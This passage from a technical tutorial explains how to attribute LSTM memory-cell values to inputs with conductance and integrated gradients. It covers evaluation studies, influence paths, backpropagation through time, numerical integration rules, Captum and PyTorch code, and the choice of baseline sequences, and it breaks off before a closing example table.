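Dhamdhere and colleagues checked these measures against ablation, which means disabling a unit and seeing how much the output changes. On 100 images, they disabled filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern at different positions) in an image classifier, one at a time. They also ran the test on 100 text samples with a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. These are the correlations between each measure and the change in the output:

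| Measure | Image network | Review network |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Conductance was clearly better than internal influence. The correlation in the review network was negative because its word vectors were mostly negative and internal influence leaves out the factor that would have corrected the sign.

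Gradient times activation did best, but Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test favours it artificially, because disabling one filter while the others keep their values is much like measuring a gradient at the actual input. Both fail in the same way when units are redundant. Suppose two units each have the value 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Disabling either one changes nothing, and the gradient at the actual input is zero, but disabling both removes the whole output. Conductance attributes 0.5 to each unit.

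I find this argument convincing as far as it goes, but it explains away an unwelcome result, so other tests matter. In the image network, disabling an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the prediction. Disabling the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on a few filters selected by each method. With five filters, the average accuracy over four tasks was 69 percent for conductance, 57 percent for gradient times activation and 49 percent for internal influence.

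Shrikumar and colleagues disabled groups of units together in a network that classifies handwritten digits, a test that should have favoured conductance. In the second layer, conductance predicted the effect with an average error of 255.7, almost the same as the 255.3 for the gradient times the unit's change from baseline. They warn against generalising from this result because the gradient method is vulnerable to saturation. DeepLIFT, which uses its own rules to pass credit backwards, had an error of only 145.7.

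All these networks were convolutional, not recurrent, so the results don't show which measure works best for memory cells. In Arora and colleagues' tests on Llama, a newer method called RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings, using one backward pass instead of ten. RelP replaces the network's nonlinear parts with linear approximations. Their version of integrated gradients moved the units' own values along a path, so they didn't test conductance.

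### Why the unit needs a time step

In an ordinary layered network, the conductances of all units in one layer add up to the change in the output, $F(x) - F(x')$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this holds without layer-specific rules. A recurrent network uses the same cells at every step, so it isn't obvious what should count as a layer.

Adding up a cell's conductance over all steps overstates its effect, because the sum counts the same signal repeatedly. Suppose a cell receives the value 2 at step 1 and keeps it unchanged until the output reads it at step 100. The cell's conductance is 2 at each of the 100 steps, so the sum is 200, although the output changed by only 2. Arora and colleagues likewise treat the same unit at different positions in a text as different units.

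The solution is to cut the network at one step. Leino and colleagues allow any cut that divides a network into two parts, not just a cut at a layer. Everything that an LSTM at step $s$ passes to the next step is in the pair $(c_s, h_s)$, so earlier inputs can affect the output only through these values. Later inputs don't pass through them at all. By the chain rule, the total change in the output splits into

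$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_j \mathrm{Cond}\big(c_s^{(j)}\big) + \sum_j \mathrm{Cond}\big(h_s^{(j)}\big) + \sum_{r>s}\sum_k A^F_{r,k}$$

where $A^F_{r,k}$ is the output's integrated-gradients attribution to feature $k$ of the input at a later step $r$. Suppose a river forecast for May is 1.1 above its value on the baseline, and the conductances through the full state on 1 March add up to 0.8. The weather after 1 March then accounts for the other 0.3. The 0.8 also equals the sum of the output's attributions to all weather up to and including 1 March, now divided among memory cells instead of days.

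The cut has to include everything that crosses it. In a network with several LSTM layers, it includes the cell and hidden states of every layer. In a model that mixes recurrent and attention layers, it also includes the stored information about past tokens that later steps can access.

The hidden state $h_s$ depends on $c_s$, so measuring the conductance of both can count the same signal twice. To avoid this, the conductance of $c_s$ must include only the signal that goes directly into the next cell state, and the signal that passes through $h_s$ must count toward $h_s$. The final step has no next cell state, and the river network of Kratzert and colleagues computes its forecast from $h_{365}$ alone, so under this rule every memory cell, including the snow cell, has zero conductance on day 365. To measure the snow cell's contribution, one can compute its conductance at an earlier step, or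 divide the last step's signal between the cell states and output gates instead of assigning it to $h_{365}$. Kratzert and colleagues investigated what drove the snow cell, but they didn't measure how much it contributed to the forecast.

### One name for two methods

Shrikumar and colleagues called their faster way of computing total conductance "Neuron Integrated Gradients". Captum, a software library of attribution methods, uses the same name for something else. Its documentation page *Neuron Attribution* describes `NeuronIntegratedGradients` as integrated gradients with the chosen neuron as the output.

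| | Shrikumar and colleagues | Captum |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much does the unit matter to the output? | Which inputs produced the unit's value? |
| Result | One number per unit | One number per input |
| What the numbers add up to | The change in the output, over a full cut | The change in the unit |
| Result in the saturation example | 1 | 2 |

Captum offers conductance separately. Its `NeuronConductance` gives a unit's conductance for each input.

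New work can still cause this confusion. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) use "Neuron Integrated Gradients" in Shrikumar and colleagues' sense to find the units that matter when a model judges whether a document fits a search query. They note that the method measures a unit's importance but doesn't identify its role. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) uses the same equivalence but keeps the name conductance, which is clearer.

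Captum can attribute a sum of units to the inputs, but it doesn't accept a sum as the unit for conductance, because the output's gradient with respect to the sum isn't defined. Many changes in the units produce the same change in their sum, and each could affect the output differently. One can still add up the conductances of the individual units.

### The route a signal takes

Conductance can show that a cell mattered at a given step, but not whether the signal entered it as new content or by changing a gate. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues divided an attribution among routes through the network in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020). They used the same language model and sentences as Lakretz and colleagues.

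Their output was the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. For the baseline, they changed only the subject and replaced its word vector with the midpoint between its singular and plural forms. Integrated gradients then gives the effect of the subject's grammatical number alone. By the chain rule, the average gradient along the path from baseline to input splits into a sum over all routes $p$ through the network:

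$$\chi = \sum_{p}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial v_1}{\partial v_0}\cdot\frac{\partial v_2}{\partial v_1}\cdots\frac{\partial v_m}{\partial v_{m-1}}\right]$$

Here $v_0, \ldots, v_m$ are the points on route $p$, which runs from the subject's word vector through the LSTM's gates and states to the output. Each product multiplies the derivatives from one point to the next, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sequences between the baseline and the input.

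One route consistently had the largest positive share. On this route, the subject's number goes through the candidate value into the first layer's cell state, then through the hidden state into the second layer's candidate value and cell state. It stays there until the verb, then passes through the hidden state to the output. This is the route we would expect if the network simply stored the number and read it out later.

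| Words between subject and verb | Routes | Main route's share, singular subject | Main route's share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| Prepositional phrase | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| Prepositional phrase and adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

The shares are fractions of the total positive attribution, for sentences in which any second noun had the same grammatical number as the subject. Even 3 percent is a lot for one of 41,561 routes, since an equal split would give each about 0.002 percent, but the other routes still account for 97 percent of the positive attribution.

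To test whether the main route was enough, Lu and colleagues kept the subject's candidate values and fixed the other gates and candidate values at their averages. In sentences with a prepositional phrase, accuracy fell from 87 to 70 percent. When they instead disabled the main route and kept the rest, accuracy fell to 51 percent, about the same as guessing. They conclude that the main route accounts for most of the network's handling of grammatical number. I would conclude only that the network needs this route, since the route alone recovers just over half of the accuracy above guessing.

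The second noun in a sentence affects the verb through the same kind of route. If its number differs from the subject's, it pushes the network towards the wrong verb form. Disabling that noun's route raised accuracy to 93 percent, higher than the intact network's.

Within the main route, two of the second layer's 650 cells stood out. Lakretz and colleagues had already found the same two by ablation. Disabling one cut accuracy from 92 to 48 percent when the subject was plural and the second noun singular, and disabling the other cut it from 87 to 54 percent when the subject was singular and the second noun plural.

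The studies have conflicting results on what these cells do. In the ablation tests, one cell mattered only for plural subjects and the other only for singular ones, and neither mattered much when the verb directly followed the subject. Lu and colleagues found that both cells carried the signal in all these cases. They suggest that setting a cell to zero may not make it neutral, which could explain the split between singular and plural. Lakretz and colleagues could also read the subject's number from other units soon after the subject, so another likely explanation for the short sentences is that the network had a backup when they disabled one cell.

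The same decomposition works with a memory cell as the endpoint, and could then separate the inputs that wrote the cell's content from those that kept its forget gate open. However, the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it would be impossible to list every route through 365 days of weather. Lu and colleagues also expected the main route's share to keep shrinking in longer sentences. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) applies the same framework to a transformer.

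### Evidence for a unit's role

None of these measures by itself shows what a unit is for. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example of the further evidence one would want. It studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers did not use integrated gradients, but inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state by hand, each a grid of values covering the game board. In 59 of them, which they called path channels, high values marked squares from which a box or the player would later move in a certain direction.

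They then tested this interpretation by erasing the memory in these channels. At each step, they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the current board. This removed any stored plan but left the channel able to respond to the board. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 percent.

Erasing more channels could explain part of that gap, so the researchers also erased only 37 of the path channels, chosen at random. The drop was still 41.3 percent. This control makes the result much stronger than a single ablation would.

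Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the values in the channels to make the network choose a different move. This worked in 86.3 percent of cases for the channels that track boxes, but in only 53.2 percent for those that track the player. The player's channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers hadn't filtered out the other cases. For comparison, they intervened using probes, simple models trained to predict future moves from the network's state, and succeeded in 82.5 percent of cases for boxes and 20.7 percent for the player. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

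## Computing the attribution through time

Anyone who can train a recurrent network can compute these attributions with the same tools. Averaging the gradients at a finite number of sequences between the baseline and the actual input approximates the integral. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, also computes the gradient for each of these sequences.

### The procedure

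To explain memory cell $j$ at step $t$, given a baseline sequence:

1. Fix the trained weights and the initial state, and turn off dropout, which randomly silences units during training.
2. Cut both sequences after step $t$, since later inputs can't affect the cell.
3. Build $m$ interpolated sequences between the baseline and the actual input, moving all steps together.
4. Run the network forward on each sequence, always from the same initial state.
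5. Backpropagate from the cell's value at step $t$ to every input at every step.
6. Average the $m$ gradients for each input.
7. Multiply each average by the input minus its baseline value.
8. Check that the attributions sum to the cell's value on the actual sequence minus its value on the baseline.

In pseudocode, with $K$ features per step:

```
x, x0 = first t steps of the input and of the baseline   # each t × K
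G = zeros(t, K)
for k = 1 to m:
    z = x0 + (k/m) * (x - x0)
    c = cell states of the network after reading z
    G = G + gradient of c[j] with respect to z
A   = (x - x0) * G / m                                   # entry by entry
gap = (value of cell j on x) - (value on x0) - sum(A)
```

The result $A$ has the same shape as the input, $t$ steps by $K$ features. For a memory cell in the river network, $A$ is a table with 365 rows and 5 columns. Summing a row gives one day's contribution, and summing a column gives one weather variable's contribution over the year.

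### Backpropagation through time

An input at step $s$ can affect the cell at step $t$ only through the states in between. Let $u_r = (c_r, h_r)$ be everything an LSTM layer passes from step $r$ to the next. The chain rule then gives the gradient as a product of step-to-step derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial c_t^{(j)}}{\partial x_s} = e_j^\top\,\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial u_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial u_{t-1}}{\partial u_{t-2}}\cdots\frac{\partial u_{s+1}}{\partial u_s}\,\frac{\partial u_s}{\partial x_s}$$

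The vector $e_j$ selects cell $j$. Each factor $\partial u_r/\partial u_{r-1}$ is a matrix that shows how every entry of one state responds to every entry of the previous state. With ten memory cells and ten hidden values, the matrix is 20 by 20. The last factor shows how the state at step $s$ responds to the input at that step.

Backpropagation through time evaluates this product from the left. It starts with $e_j$ and multiplies by the matrix for step $t$, which gives the target's sensitivity to each entry of the previous state. Another multiplication gives the sensitivity to the state before that, and so on back to the start. At each step $s$, multiplying by $\partial u_s/\partial x_s$ gives the gradient for that step's inputs. One backward pass therefore gives all 1,825 gradients for a river sequence.

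### A leaky cell by hand

Consider a cell that loses a tenth of its content at each step and adds the new input:

$$c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + x_t$$

The cell starts at zero and receives the inputs 10, 0, 0 and 2. The baseline is a sequence of zeros, which keeps the cell at zero.

| Step | Input | Cell value | Gradient of the final value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.729 | 7.29 |
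| 2 | 0 | 9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 9.29 | 1 | 2 |

The gradient is 1 at the last step and is multiplied by 0.9 for each step back. The attributions sum to 9.29, the cell's final value.

Steps 2 and 3 get zero attribution because their inputs equal the baseline. The cell is still sensitive to those inputs. One extra unit of input at step 3 would have raised the final value by 0.9.

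A single gradient is enough here because the cell is linear, so every sequence on the path gives the same four numbers. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses a similar shortcut for some nonlinear networks. If a network has no bias terms and its output doubles whenever all its inputs double, one gradient gives the exact attributions for a zero baseline. An LSTM doesn't qualify, because $\sigma$ and tanh don't scale in this way.

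If the target is instead $\tanh(c_4)$, its value is 1.000 to three decimals, and saturation reduces the gradient-times-input total to 0.0000003. Integrated gradients uses the average gradient over the path, so it attributes 0.78 to the first input and 0.22 to the last, in the same proportion as before.

In an LSTM, even the cell state needs gradients at more than one point on the path, because a forget gate replaces the constant 0.9 and its value changes as the inputs move along the path. The gradient for the first input then depends on how the later inputs change the gates.

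### Direct and indirect routes in an LSTM

For an LSTM, each step-to-step derivative has four blocks:

$$\frac{\partial u_r}{\partial u_{r-1}} = \begin{pmatrix} \mathrm{diag}(f_r) & \Psi_r \\ D_r\,\mathrm{diag}(f_r) & D_r\Psi_r + O_r \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row contains the response of the new cell state, first to the old cell state and then to the old hidden state. The bottom row contains the same responses for the new hidden state. The remaining symbols are

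$$\Psi_r = \mathrm{diag}\big(c_{r-1} f_r (1-f_r)\big)U_f + \mathrm{diag}\big(g_r i_r (1-i_r)\big)U_i + \mathrm{diag}\big(i_r(1-g_r^2)\big)U_g$$

$$D_r = \mathrm{diag}\big(o_r(1-\tanh^2 c_r)\big), \qquad O_r = \mathrm{diag}\big(o_r(1-o_r)\tanh c_r\big)U_o$$

where all products inside the brackets are entry by entry. The three terms of $\Psi_r$ are the effects of the old hidden state on the cell through the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate value. $D_r$ is the effect of the cell state on its own reading, and $O_r$ is the effect of the old hidden state through the output gate.

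The direct route stays in the top-left block at every step. Its part of the gradient is

$$\Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} f_r^{(j)}\Big)\,\frac{\partial c_s^{(j)}}{\partial x_s}$$

The product of forget gates measures how much of a change in the cell at step $s$ remains at step $t$. The other factor is the input's immediate effect on the cell through the candidate value and gates at step $s$. All other routes pass through at least one hidden state, which feeds into the gates and candidate values of any cell.

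The direct route alone can be a poor approximation of the full gradient. For example, in a single cell with $f = 0.9$, $D = 0.5$, $\Psi = 0.2$ and $O = 0$ at every step, the product of forget gates after 20 steps is 0.12, but the cell's full sensitivity to its old value is still 0.9, because the hidden state keeps feeding the signal back. If $\Psi$ is −0.2 instead, the feedback weakens the signal, and the full sensitivity is only 0.013.

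*h-detach* (Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) separated these routes to study how LSTMs train. It derived gradients for the weights rather than the inputs, but the step-to-step matrices are the same in both cases. Each step along a hidden-state route multiplies the gradient by the recurrent weights $U$, so large weights can make it far larger than the gradient along the direct route.

To find out which route matters for long memories, researchers randomly blocked gradients during training. On one task, recognising handwritten digits from 784 pixels shown one at a time, a normal LSTM reached 98.5 percent accuracy. When they blocked some of the gradients through the cell state, no run passed 60 percent.

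On another task, in which the network had to repeat ten symbols after a delay of 300 steps, blocking some of the gradients through the hidden states instead raised the best accuracy from about 82 to 100 percent.

These results concern learning, and they don't justify blocking gradients through the hidden states when computing attributions. Blocking them removes part of the gradient, so the attributions no longer sum to the change in the cell. A separate calculation with all hidden-state gradients blocked at every step can still be useful, because it gives the credit that travels by the direct route. Subtracting this from the full attribution gives the credit for the indirect routes.

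### Integration rules

The pseudocode uses the right-hand Riemann sum, which averages the gradient at evenly spaced points, including the actual input but not the baseline. Kratzert and colleagues used this rule in their river study. Captum also offers left-hand, midpoint and trapezoid rules, but its default is Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which uses unevenly spaced points with different weights.

With $m$ points, Gauss-Legendre quadrature is exact for any polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, designed a graph network around this fact. They used only sums, products and squares, so the gradient along the path was a polynomial of degree at most 15, and eight points reduced the error to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The rule isn't guaranteed to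 be exact for an LSTM, because $\sigma$ and tanh aren't polynomials, but it still works well when the gradient changes smoothly.

The leaky cell with the target $\tanh(c_4)$ shows how much the rule can matter. The attributions should sum to 1.000.

| Points | Sum with the right-hand rule | Sum with Gauss-Legendre |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.088 | 1.120 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.907 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

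Almost all of the rise in tanh happens in the first fifth of the path, which four evenly spaced points miss entirely. Ten Gauss-Legendre points are more accurate here than 1,000 evenly spaced ones, so a step count is a poor guide to accuracy unless the integration rule is also named.

### The completeness gap

Since exact attributions would sum to the change in the target, any shortfall or excess comes from the numerical integration, apart from rounding. The completeness gap measures this error, usually as a fraction:

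$$\text{gap} = \frac{\big|F(x) - F(x') - \sum_{s,k} A_{s,k}\big|}{\big|F(x) - F(x')\big|}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend always checking that the attributions sum to approximately the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline, and adding steps if they don't. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5 percent.

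The fraction is a bad measure when the target barely changes. A memory cell may end near its baseline value because large positive and negative attributions cancel, and a tiny numerical error is then a large percentage of the change. In such cases, it makes more sense to compare the error with the cell's normal range or with the sum of the attributions' absolute values.

The gap can also be small when individual attributions are wrong. If the attribution to one day is 0.1 too high and the attribution to another is 0.1 too low, the errors cancel in the sum. Doubling the number of steps and comparing individual attributions can reveal such errors.

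*Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) applies both checks to networks that predict a property of porous crystals. A score counted as stable if doubling the number of steps changed it by no more than 5 percent plus a small fixed allowance. For one network, the share of crystals with a gap within 5 percent rose from 96.4 percent at 256 steps to 99.2 percent at 512.

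Neither check can show that the attributions are a good explanation of the cell, only that the computer has evaluated the formula accurately.

### Why sharp gates and long memories need more steps

A gate's value moves from 0.12 to 0.88 as the weighted sum inside $\sigma$ rises from −2 to 2. If that sum changes by 40 between the baseline and the actual input, most of the switching happens in a tenth of the path. The gradient has a narrow peak there, and widely spaced points may miss it or give it too much weight.

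Long memories add a second difficulty because they multiply many gate values together. Suppose a cell starts at 1 in both sequences, and the later inputs raise its forget gate from 0.9 on the baseline to 0.99 on the actual sequence. Suppose also that the gate rises linearly along the path and has the same value at every time step. After 10 steps, the cell is 0.556 higher on the actual sequence than on the baseline. Approximating the integral with the right-hand rule at four points gives 0.617, which is 11 percent too high.

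After 100 steps, the true difference is 0.366, but the same four points give 0.926, about two and a half times as large. Half of the rise now comes in the last 8 percent of the path because 0.99 to the power of 100 is far larger than 0.98 to the power of 100, even though the gate is no sharper than before. Even 50 evenly spaced points give a result about 9 percent too high.

Captum's default of 50 Gauss-Legendre points would give the exact integral in this case, because the gradient along the path is a polynomial of degree 99. A memory held over 365 steps would need 183 points for an exact result, although fewer might be accurate enough.

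### Step counts in practice

Kratzert and colleagues did not report the gap that remained after their 1,000 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for their LSTM translation system, more than for their other networks, because it was highly nonlinear. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* found 128 steps sufficient for AlexNet, an image classifier, when compared with a 300-step reference.

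Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, needed far fewer steps for a graph network that forecasts the weather six hours ahead. The attributions changed little after 4 steps. For the 50 forecasts with the largest errors, 4 steps recovered a median of 96 percent of the change in the output, but the gap sometimes exceeded 5 percent, so they recommend 8 steps when a GPU is available. In a forecast for Hurricane Laura, 4 steps recovered 99.4 percent of the change for temperature and 98.8 percent for precipitation, while 64 steps recovered 99.99 percent.

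These results don't justify using 4 integration steps for a memory cell. Lucatelli and colleagues explained their network's outputs, not its internal units, and the network took only two past states of the atmosphere as input. It also copied the latest value of the forecast variable to the output, so it only had to compute a correction. The copy is linear, so attributing it takes only one gradient. A river LSTM has no such copy and multiplies gates over 365 time steps.

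Other recent studies used anything from 20 steps to more than 2,000:

- *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) used 20 steps for models that recommend items from a user's history.
- *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings from 100 to 1,500 on language models. The gap levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but Qwen needed more, so the final experiments used 1,000 for it.
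- *XU-RS* (2026), also on language models, used 512 points for 123 baselines and 2,048 for another five. This took 28 percent of the points that 2,048 for every baseline would have required.

The approach in *XU-RS* suits memory cells well because only some sequences push gates through sharp transitions. One can start with Captum's default of 50 points, compute the gap, and double the number of points until both the sum and the individual attributions stop changing much.

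### Getting the cell state out of PyTorch

According to the documentation for the deep-learning library PyTorch, its standard *LSTM* module returns the last layer's hidden state for every step, but the cell state only for the final step. If the network reads in one direction, one can cut the sequence at the target step so that the final cell state is the one to explain. One can also write the loop with PyTorch's *LSTMCell*, which computes one step at a time and returns both states.

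Captum's `NeuronIntegratedGradients` can in principle explain a unit inside an existing network. The user names a layer and supplies a selector for the unit. If the layer returns several tensors (arrays of numbers), the selector can be a function that receives them all and returns one number per sequence. But a PyTorch LSTM returns its hidden and cell states as a pair nested inside another pair, a case that Captum's documentation doesn't cover.

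It is simpler to wrap the LSTM in a small model whose output is the cell:

```python
class CellValue(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, lstm, j):
        super().__init__()
        self.lstm, self.j = lstm, j

    def forward(self, x):              # sequences × steps × features
        _, (h_n, c_n) = self.lstm(x)
        return c_n[-1, :, self.j]      # cell j of the last layer

ig = IntegratedGradients(CellValue(lstm, j))
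A, gap = ig.attribute(x[:, :t], baselines=x0[:, :t],
                      n_steps=200, return_convergence_delta=True)
```

This code assumes an LSTM created with `batch_first=True`. With the wrapper, ordinary integrated gradients treats the cell as the output and can also return the completeness gap, which Captum calls the convergence delta. According to Captum's source code, the neuron version returns only the attributions, so its users have to check the sum themselves.

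If a nonzero initial state is passed to Captum as an extra input, Captum repeats it along the first dimension, which it treats as the batch. But PyTorch puts the layers first in an LSTM's initial state. The wrapper can avoid this mismatch by creating the state itself.

### Errors and silent mistakes

People normally run a trained network in evaluation mode, which turns dropout off. On a GPU, PyTorch can run LSTMs with Nvidia's cuDNN library, which doesn't support a backward pass in this mode. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Been getting this error RuntimeError* explains that cuDNN doesn't store the intermediate results during evaluation. Captum's *FAQ* recommends turning cuDNN off with `torch.backends.cudnn.enabled = False`.

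Another solution, from the thread *Selectively disable LSTM dropout*, is to put only the LSTM layer into training mode, which also turns its dropout back on. PyTorch applies this dropout only between stacked LSTM layers, so a single-layer network is unaffected. With several layers, one also has to set the dropout rate to zero, or each pass will run a slightly different network.

The cuDNN error stops the program, but other mistakes let it run and produce plausible numbers. If a model calls the same module repeatedly, as a hand-written loop over `LSTMCell` does, Captum's layer and neuron methods generally explain only the last call, which is the right step only if the sequence ends at the target. Code written for training on long sequences may also detach the state between segments. This blocks gradients, so every input before the last detachment gets zero attribution, however much it contributed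 to the cell.

Even short implementations can contain errors. A teaching version of integrated gradients in a Stanford course notebook (Potts, 2022) computes the interpolated input as `(base + (k/m)) * (x - base)` instead of `base + (k/m) * (x - base)`. The result is still correct with a baseline of zero, but with a baseline of 1 and an input of 3, the halfway point comes out as 3 instead of 2.

The leaky cell makes a good first test for new code, which should return 7.29, 0, 0 and 2. But it can't detect Potts's error, because a linear cell has the same gradient everywhere. A second test should use a nonlinear target and a nonzero baseline.

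### Words and other tokens

A language model receives each token as a vocabulary index, and the gradient with respect to an index is undefined. The inputs for integrated gradients are therefore the embeddings, the vectors that the network looks up for each token. Captum's `LayerIntegratedGradients` can attribute the wrapped cell to the embedding layer's output. It returns one number per embedding dimension for each token, and summing these numbers gives the token's signed attribution.

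Some studies combine the dimensions differently. The recommendation benchmark uses the length of each step's attribution vector, which is the square root of the sum of squares. For attributions of 3 and −3, the sum is zero but the length is about 4.2. Lengths have no sign and don't add up to the change in the target, so they can be used to rank tokens but not to divide a memory cell's value among them.

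### The cost of explaining many steps

With 1,000 interpolation steps, explaining one cell at the end of a 365-day sequence takes 365,000 LSTM updates forward and the same number backward. The interpolated sequences don't depend on one another, so a GPU can process them together. Memory is usually the limit, because Captum copies the input for every step. For 512 tokens with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, 1,000 copies fill about 8 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, not counting the network's internal values. With the `internal_batch_size` setting, Captum processes the copies in smaller groups, which takes longer but keeps the number of steps the same.

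Tracking how a cell's attributions change over time takes much more computation, because the cell's value on each day is a separate target. One forward pass gives all of these values, but each one needs its own backward pass. Explaining the cell on all 365 days of one sequence takes 183 times as many backward updates as explaining only the last day, or about 67 million with 1,000 steps. Explaining all ten cells takes ten times as many.

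Kratzert and colleagues repeated computation in a different way when they analyzed how far back the forecasts reached. Each daily forecast had its own 365-day input window, so they couldn't share forward passes between days. With more than 4,700 test days and 1,000 steps per forecast, the analysis required over 4.7 million forward and backward passes for each river, which is manageable for a network with ten cells but not for a large language model.

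Explaining every step separately is often unnecessary. If the question is about a cell's average value in March, that average can be the target, and one backward pass per interpolated sequence covers the whole month. This requires the cell's value on each day, which the `LSTMCell` loop provides. For a slowly changing cell, explaining every tenth day may show the same pattern with a tenth of the computation.

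## Choosing the baseline sequence

A memory cell's attributions sum to the difference between its values on the actual and baseline sequences, so they explain its value only relative to the baseline. If the cell holds 2.2 in March, the baseline could be average weather, a dry winter or last year's winter, and the same day can receive a different attribution under each.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed how large the effect can be. They trained a network on climate simulations to estimate the planet's average temperature, without the year-to-year noise, from a map of one year's temperatures. For the 2022 map from one simulation, the network's estimate was 15.4°C. They then attributed this one estimate to the regions of the map, using four baselines:

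| Baseline map | Network's estimate for the baseline | Sum of the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | 15.4°C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C |

With the zero baseline, most of the credit went to a broad band between 55°S and 55°N, which is roughly why the Earth isn't at freezing point. With the 1850–1880 baseline, the Himalayas, which had not stood out before, were among the most important regions, and much of the deep tropics no longer was. The baseline mattered far more than the attribution method, since a second method, Deep SHAP, gave almost identical maps whenever it used the same baseline.

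Mamalakis and colleagues argue that the choice of baseline is more open when a network predicts a quantity than when it classifies inputs, because the classes already supply a comparison. The choice is also more open for a memory cell, since its output is a quantity with no classes to compare.

### The cell's value on the baseline run

Suppose that on an all-zero baseline sequence, the bias terms keep a cell's forget gate at 0.9 and add 0.1 to the cell at every step. The cell's value then climbs from 0 towards 1.0. If its value after a year of actual weather is 2.2, the attributions sum to only 1.2, the difference from the baseline value. If it is 0.4, they sum to −0.6, even though the cell's value is positive.

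The baseline value also depends on the time step. In this example it is 0.41 after 5 steps and 0.99 after 50, so an actual value of 2.2 leaves 1.79 to explain at step 5 and 1.21 at step 50. Published attributions for a cell should include its actual value, its baseline value and the difference. Without these numbers, readers can't tell whether the inputs account for most of the cell's value or for a small departure from what the biases produce anyway.

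Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and on which the network's score is near zero. A memory cell doesn't need to be near zero on the baseline, since the method attributes only the difference between the cell's values on the input and on the baseline, but the baseline should still contain no signal. They warn that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring an image classifier's "elephant" score to zero. Such a picture would be a terrible baseline, because the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. Searching for an input sequence that leaves the cell at exactly zero is a bad idea for the same reason, since the search could return a year of odd weather whose effects cancel.

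### Initial states and inputs that never change

Kratzert and colleagues' river model starts every 365-day window from a zero state, so its initial state needs no attribution. For networks that carry their state over from earlier data, there are two reasonable ways to treat the initial state.

If the input and baseline runs both start from the network's actual state at the beginning of the window, the attributions cover only the inputs inside the window, given everything that came before. Alternatively, the initial state can be treated as an additional input with its own baseline, such as zero, so that it also receives a share of the attribution.

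The leaky cell from the previous section keeps 0.9 of its content at each step and receives 10, 0, 0 and 2. If it starts at 5 instead of 0, it ends at 12.57, of which 3.28 comes from the initial state. If the actual and baseline runs share this initial state, the baseline value is 3.28 and the inputs' attributions sum to 9.29. If the initial state is treated as another input, with a baseline of 0, the baseline value is 0 and the initial state is attributed 3.28. The other inputs' attributions are the same in both cases because this cell is linear. In an LSTM they would generally differ, since the initial state also affects the gates.

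A zero initial state may not be the state that the baseline weather would have produced. To compare a year of actual weather with a world where the weather had always been dry, one can run the network on dry weather until its state settles, then start the baseline run from that state. The actual and baseline runs then start from different states, so the initial state must be included among the attributed inputs. Otherwise the attributions won't sum to the difference in the unit's value between the two runs.

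Choosing a baseline also means choosing values for the static inputs. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for scaling* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), an LSTM predicts how water moves through the soil of a small Chinese watershed. Its inputs include fixed soil properties, such as how easily water passes through each layer. If the baseline has the same soil properties as the actual sequence, they receive zero attribution, and the attributions describe the effects of rain and soil moisture in that soil. With different properties in the baseline, the attributions also reflect the difference between the two soils.

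When tracing memory back to past events, it is usually better to keep static inputs at their actual values in the baseline. If the baseline changes them, each static input's total attribution is the sum over all steps, because the network receives that input again at every step. How that total is split across steps shouldn't count as evidence that the network remembers a particular day.

### Zero usually means average

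*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) describes zero as the typical baseline for time series. In standardised data, such as the river network's inputs, zero is the variable's mean rather than the absence of a signal.

Suppose daily rain has a mean of 3 mm and a standard deviation of 6 mm. A dry day becomes (0 − 3) / 6 = −0.5. The all-zero baseline is therefore a year with 3 mm of rain every single day, or 1,095 mm in total. A truly dry baseline has −0.5 on every day. For a linear cell that gains 0.2 for each standardised unit of rain, the shares are as follows:

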